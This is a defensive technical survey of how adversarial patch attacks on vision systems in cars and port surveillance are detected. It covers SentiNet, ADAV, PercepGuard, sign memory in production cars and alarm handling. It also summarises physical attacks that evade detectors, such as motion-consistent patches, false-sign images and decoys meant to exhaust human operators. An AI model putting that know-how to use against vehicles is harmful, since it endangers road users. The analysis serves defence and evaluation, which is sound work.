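Testers then have to print and photograph the strongest patches, because digital tests can rank the defences wrongly. Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences against clothes designed to beat three detectors at once. Jedi came first in the digital test but fifth on real clothes.

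To test SentiNet against an attacker who knows how it works, researchers would optimize small universal patches at varying positions against the heatmap, the subtraction, the pasting test and the boundary together. They would then print the best patches, photograph them, and count how many photographs fool the model without being detected.

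## Using a detector in a working camera system

Detection rates and false alarm rates apply to single pictures, but a camera running at 30 frames a second produces 108,000 pictures an hour. A false alarm rate that looks low in a results table can still produce more false alarms than an operator can handle.

### From a rate to alarms per hour

SentiNet wrongly flagged 9.8% of the clean frames in the banana video. At 30 frames a second, that is about 10,600 false alarms an hour, or three every second. The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common attacks are:

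$$\Pr(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of frames that contain an attack, $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the false alarm rate. If one frame in 10,000 contains an attack and SentiNet catches 93.7% of those, as it did in the video, about one alarm in 1,050 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one frame in 10,700. Showing that a detector's false alarm rate is that low would take about 32,000 independent clean frames with no false alarms.

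Chou and colleagues proposed a majority vote over every ten frames. If the vote needs at least six flagged frames and the frames are independent, the chance of a false alarm per vote is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}F^k(1-F)^{10-k}=0.00013$$

With 10,800 votes an hour, that gives one or two false alarms an hour. Counting a tie (five flagged frames out of ten) as an alarm raises the figure to 16.

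But neighbouring frames are not independent, since a shop sign that sets off the detector in one frame will probably set it off in the next. The table shows how quickly this dependence removes the benefit of voting. It uses a standard beta-binomial model, in which the false alarm rate varies between blocks of ten frames but still averages 9.8%.

| Correlation between frames in a block | False alarms an hour after voting |
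|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 94 |
| 0.5 | About 760 |
| 1 (all ten frames always agree) | About 1,060 |

Nobody has published the correlation for SentiNet, so an operator should run the vote on many hours of clean video from the actual camera and count the false alarms.

Attacks also persist across frames. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tested patches on three driving systems built on vision-language models, and the errors typically lasted six to eight consecutive frames. A system that accepts an output once three to five frames agree would therefore accept the attacker's output. Voting on a patch detector's alarms can still help, because a patch that stays in view gives the detector more chances to flag it.

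### How long a check takes

The SentiNet paper gives a total running time of 2.5 seconds per picture, but its own measurements add up to almost twice that.

| Step | Measured | Used in the stated total |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the picture into segments | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Grad-CAM | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Running the network on the test pictures | 2.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Total | 4.9 s | 2.5 s |

Chou and colleagues blame their software for the slow network run and use a published time for VGG-16 instead. They also assume that this time stays the same however many pictures the network processes at once. With three candidate regions and 100 test pictures, SentiNet has to classify 600 pictures, half with a pasted region and half with the inert pattern. An estimate of 0.1 seconds is therefore optimistic for the Tesla K80 graphics card they used, though current cards are much faster.

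A car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres in 2.5 seconds and 68 metres in 4.9. Checking only one frame every 2.5 seconds would cut SentiNet's false alarms to about 141 an hour. But one alarm in 1,050 would still be real, the same share as before, and a patch in view for two seconds might never be checked.

A system must process each frame within 33 milliseconds to keep up with 30 frames a second. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* compares the speeds of several defences on one Nvidia T4 card. These speeds include the time taken by the object detector.

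| Defence | Frames a second, clean video | Frames a second, attacked video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 63 |
| ADAV | 56 | 20 |
| LGS | 35 | 35 |
| JPEG compression | 8 | 8 |

ADAV easily keeps up with a camera running at 30 frames a second until it detects a possible attack. It then falls below that rate, so the system has to skip frames or let them queue when a delay is most dangerous. Most of the other methods are even slower, although their speeds were measured on different hardware. NutNet could process about 14 frames a second and PatchCleanser one or two, while PAD would take more than 20 seconds per frame.

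### Comparing a frame with the recent past

Real objects rarely vanish suddenly, and ADAV uses this to find hiding attacks. It compares the object detector's raw output for the current frame with the output from half a second earlier. For YOLOv5s, the output is a list of 25,200 candidate boxes with their scores, and ADAV computes the mean squared difference between the two lists. The difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) between two clean frames and 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when only the later frame contained a patch.

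If the difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV makes a saliency map of what caused it and covers each small square whose total saliency exceeds

$$n=\tilde{x}+\lambda Q$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the median total for the picture, $Q$ is the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the totals), and $\lambda$ is a constant chosen in advance. ADAV then runs the object detector again and stores the repaired output, which becomes the reference for the frame half a second later.

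If both sets of differences followed a bell curve, a threshold of 36 would flag about 4.5% of clean frames and miss about 1% of attacked ones. ADAV did worse in the actual test, which used 100 clean driving videos and 100 copies with a moving patch pasted in. For large patches, it caught 95% of attacked frames, and 83% of its alarms were real. Together with its overall accuracy of 88%, these figures imply that it flagged about 19% of clean frames. The 83% figure depends on about half of the test frames containing an attack. If one frame in 10,000 were attacked, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be real.

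These false alarms do little harm because ADAV may then find no square to cover. The object detector's average precision across all classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.46 to 0.44 on clean video and rose from 0.22 to 0.36 on attacked video.

ADAV assumes that the first half-second of video is clean, and it detected only 52% of frames with smaller patches. The paper argues that small patches are weak attacks, but a patch on a sign ahead of a car starts small and grows as the car approaches. If ADAV misses the patch early on, it stores the attacked output as a clean reference, and later frames may then look consistent with it. The test patches appeared suddenly mid-video, which makes them easier for ADAV to detect than a patch that grows gradually.

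### Checking whether the movement fits the label

Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, present PercepGuard, which looks for wrong labels instead of missing objects. Most driving systems already follow each object from frame to frame, and PercepGuard works from the resulting sequence of boxes without looking at the pixels:

1. For each new frame $i$, it takes the object's box $b_i=(x_i,y_i,h_i,w_i)$, which gives the position of the centre, the height and the width.
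2. A recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, combines the box with its summary of the earlier ones: $g_i=R(b_i,g_{i-1})$.
3. A final layer predicts a class from $g_i$, such as "car" or "person".
4. Once it has seen enough frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm if this class differs from the object detector's label.

Suppose a patch on the car in front makes the object detector label it a person. The bounding box is still wide and stays in the middle of the picture while both vehicles travel at 40 miles an hour, so PercepGuard predicts "car" from the box and raises an alarm because the two labels disagree.

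Man and colleagues found that five frames were enough, which they convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. However, the test videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered about one second of movement. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so the result may not hold at 30 frames a second.

PercepGuard had a false alarm rate of 5% per tracked object, not per frame, on real driving videos. At that rate, it would raise 50 false alarms in an hour if a car's camera tracked 1,000 objects in that time.

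The table shows detection rates for patches meant to make the system label a car as a person, in images 416 pixels wide. An adaptive attacker also tries to change the shape of the bounding box, for example from wide to tall.

| Attack | Information PercepGuard uses | 20-pixel patch | 60-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adaptive | Boxes | 99.63% | 100% |
| Adaptive | Boxes | 98.74% | 85.67% |
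| Adaptive | Boxes, the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object | Not tested | 99.35% |

Speed helps because a tall box can look like a pedestrian, but pedestrians can't move at 40 miles an hour. The last row comes from a driving simulator, where the false alarm rate was 8%. The detection rate fell to 85.26% when the attacker could also falsify the speed sensor, and to 72.74% when the attacker could falsify the laser scanner (LiDAR) as well.

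PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks on real roads and in a car park. The attacks used a 40-inch screen or a projector to display people, stop signs and computed patches on the back of a vehicle. PercepGuard missed two attacks when the vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian. These are good results, although with only 45 attacks the confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 85% to 99%, and none of the patches was printed.

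Attacks that keep the movement plausible evade detection much more often. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a physical attack that draws a camera-guided tracking system closer to its target. When the attack was designed to stay consistent across frames, PercepGuard detected it only 2.8% of the time, which is below its usual false alarm rate. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), the attacker shifts bounding boxes slightly without changing the label. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes.

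*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) achieves a similar effect with a fixed pattern on a vehicle. The pattern looks different as the viewing angle changes, and is designed to make the vehicle's estimated 3D box drift smoothly from frame to frame. A check for sudden jumps would probably miss this drift, which resembles the smooth motion of a real vehicle changing lanes.

### Adding other cameras, models and sensors

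Several later detectors look for other kinds of disagreement. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks an object's parts, such as a person's pose, as well as its bounding box. The paper reports that an adaptive attacker needs perturbations 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on tracking. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier on overlapping views from several cameras and on consecutive moments. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares an object detector with a model that outlines each object, and treats a disagreement as a sign of attack. This method needs no examples of attacks, but it would miss a patch that fools both models in the same way.

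Adding a second kind of sensor makes a detector harder to fool with a printed pattern. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) applies PercepGuard's idea to boats approaching a port. PercepGuard takes both the label and the movement from the camera, so one patch can affect both. Reifschneider's method still takes the label from the camera but measures movement with radar. It raises an alarm if a boat moves too fast for its class or approaches the protected site too quickly.

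The same system also has a simpler rule, which raises an alarm if radar shows a boat and the camera doesn't. This covers hiding attacks, which PercepGuard can't detect. In digital tests, patches on the hull hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, but none of the 420 patch configurations made the camera label a hostile boat as harmless. A physical disguise could cause that mislabeling, and it would pass the radar rule because both sensors would still report a boat.

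The movement checks caught 94% to 95% of simulated boats that the camera labelled recreational and that headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots. They also flagged 4.9% of harmless approaches overall and 12.3% of those by recreational boats, whose movements vary more. Reifschneider used recorded position reports in place of radar and assumed that the system always matches each radar track to the right boat. A port would need to test both assumptions with its own equipment.

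These checks can be fast because they process a short list of objects rather than millions of pixels. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a check that ran 41 times a second on laser scanner data.

### Published attacks on four production cars

The system around a model can also defeat an attack without any patch detector. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published hiding attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. One was RP2, the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues. Wang's team had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each attack on two public object detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars.

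The team drove past the printed signs at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park, in sunlight of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Two of the cars could detect stop signs and three could detect speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, public model, car and sign. They ran each combination three times.

Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked. Both were against the stop-sign function of the same car, and both succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

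Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination precisely. An attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in 5% of such tests, because $(1-0.63)^3\approx0.05$. For the same reason, three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted all the sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

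### Why remembering a sign makes it harder to hide

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars they tested keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, which may explain many of the failures. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. The three cars still displayed the sign correctly. To hide a sign from these cars, an attack has to work every time the car could recognize the sign, whereas an attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once.

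Suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to recognize a sign and the attack succeeds with probability $x$ each time. The chances of success for the whole approach are then

$$\text{hiding}=x^m\qquad\qquad\text{appearing}=1-(1-x)^m$$

| Success at each chance | Hiding, 5 chances | Appearing, 5 chances |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | Over 99.9% |

Success varies with distance, so the full formula for hiding divides the approach into $n$ ranges with success rates $f_1$ to $f_n$:

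$$\text{hiding}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance at which the car can first recognize the sign, $v$ is its speed and $t$ is the time it needs to memorize the sign. Wang and colleagues measured these rates for printed RP2 stickers, using the model the stickers were designed for:

| Distance | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
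| Frames in which the sign was hidden | 41.8% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 65.4% | 99.9% | 100% |

The attack's average success rate is 56.8%, but at 30 miles an hour (13.4 metres a second), the formula gives 15% with a memorizing time of one second and 2% with half a second. Averaged over a range of speeds and memorizing times, the result is 6.6%. Most of the drop comes from the attack's weakness between 5 and 10 metres.

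Wang and colleagues calculated that another attack, SIB, had success rates of 45.1% for hiding a sign and 87.6% for making one appear. When they transferred the attack to other models, the rates were 12.4% and 64.2%.

The formulas have the same weakness as the ten-frame vote because they treat the chances as independent. If an attack tends to work either throughout an approach or not at all, hiding an object is easier than the formulas predict, and making one appear is harder.

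A car that first sees a sign from 50 metres away has 22 seconds to recognize it at 5 miles an hour but less than 4 seconds at 30, so the slow test gave the cars many more chances than they would have on a road. For the RP2 stickers, the formula gives about 0.001% at 5 miles an hour and 15% at 30.

Memory can't fully explain the results either. One of the four cars did not keep the stop sign in memory once the sign was gone, yet every attack on that car failed. The car on which two attacks succeeded does keep signs in memory, so its model must have failed to detect the sign throughout the approach.

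### Attacks that did fool production cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, had much more success with a different goal, which was to make a car misread the number on a speed limit sign. They drove one production car past altered signs on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h, over several hours of changing daylight. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs did so on almost every lap.

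The 40% figure comes from carefully chosen signs. The team showed about 1,500 candidates on a television, photographed them from many positions, and ran the photographs through a classifier they had not used to design the signs. They kept about 100 that fooled the classifier in more than 90% of the usable views, then picked the final set by hand. Wang and colleagues did not select attacks this way, so the gap between 40% and 6.7% doesn't show that cars became safer between the two studies. Making a car read a wrong number also has an advantage over hiding a sign, because the car may remember the false reading.

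Some of the signs froze the car's sign reader for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues could not find out why, but they counted the freeze as a successful attack because it disabled the system. They counted an attack as failed when the car did not react, although missing a speed limit could matter too.

A more recent test fits the prediction that false signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but are recognized as signs by sign-recognition systems. Their attack, DiffSign, worked in 97% of runs on two production cars, with ten runs for each scenario. Between runs, they drove away and made sure the car had cleared the sign from its memory.

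The team ran the car test on a sunny afternoon, but also filmed the pictures in other light and ran the frames through an object detector. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. Even the night-time rate could be enough against a car that stores the signs it recognizes, because the attack then needs only one recognition.

### What to do when the alarm goes off

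An alarm is useful only if the system responds to it, but every response gives attackers a reason to set off alarms on purpose.

**Covering the suspect region** keeps the system running, but may also hide something important. PAD removed people along with their patches in the benchmark's photographs, and an attacker could try to cause this by placing a suspicious pattern next to a pedestrian. A vehicle can guard against this by running the object detector on both the original and the covered picture and treating anything found in either as a possible obstacle. However, this also keeps false objects created by an appearing attack.

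**Rejecting the frame** keeps the system from acting on a false label, but a patch that stays in view can leave it without usable frames for as long as the patch is there. A car at 50 km/h travels more than 800 metres for each minute its sign reader is frozen. The system should continue to track objects it has already detected, rely on its other sensors, and limit how long it can go without an accepted frame.

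**Slowing down** unexpectedly can cause a rear-end collision. In a driving simulator, DiffSign's false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. If a car braked at every detector alarm, an attacker could stop it with any pattern that triggers the detector. If one alarm in 1,050 is real, braking makes sense only when failing to brake for a real attack is more than about 1,050 times as harmful as braking unnecessarily. A mild response, such as leaving a larger gap to the vehicle in front, needs much less certainty than an emergency stop.

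Man and colleagues recommend sending the alarm to the vehicle's planning software as a warning, not as an instruction to ignore the object. The planner can consider it along with the vehicle's speed, the traffic behind and data from the other sensors. If PercepGuard flags the label "person" as suspect, for example, something is still in the road, and the car should avoid hitting it whatever it is.

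**Calling a person** works best when there is time to look. The ADAV paper criticizes DetectorGuard, the certified method for object detectors, because it only raises an alert and leaves the rest to a human. A driver may have only a second or two to respond, while a security guard can replay the recording. But a guard who spends 30 seconds on each alarm can review only 120 an hour, and a single camera with a ten-frame vote and a correlation of only 0.1 would produce 94 false alarms an hour. An attacker could add more with harmless decoys until the guard stops taking the alarms seriously.

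People also miss events when they are paying attention. Reifschneider cites a simulated surveillance exercise in which two-thirds of the operators missed an important event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices. Combining all the alarms from one object into a single report would reduce the workload, but the system should report the object again if it moves or its label changes.
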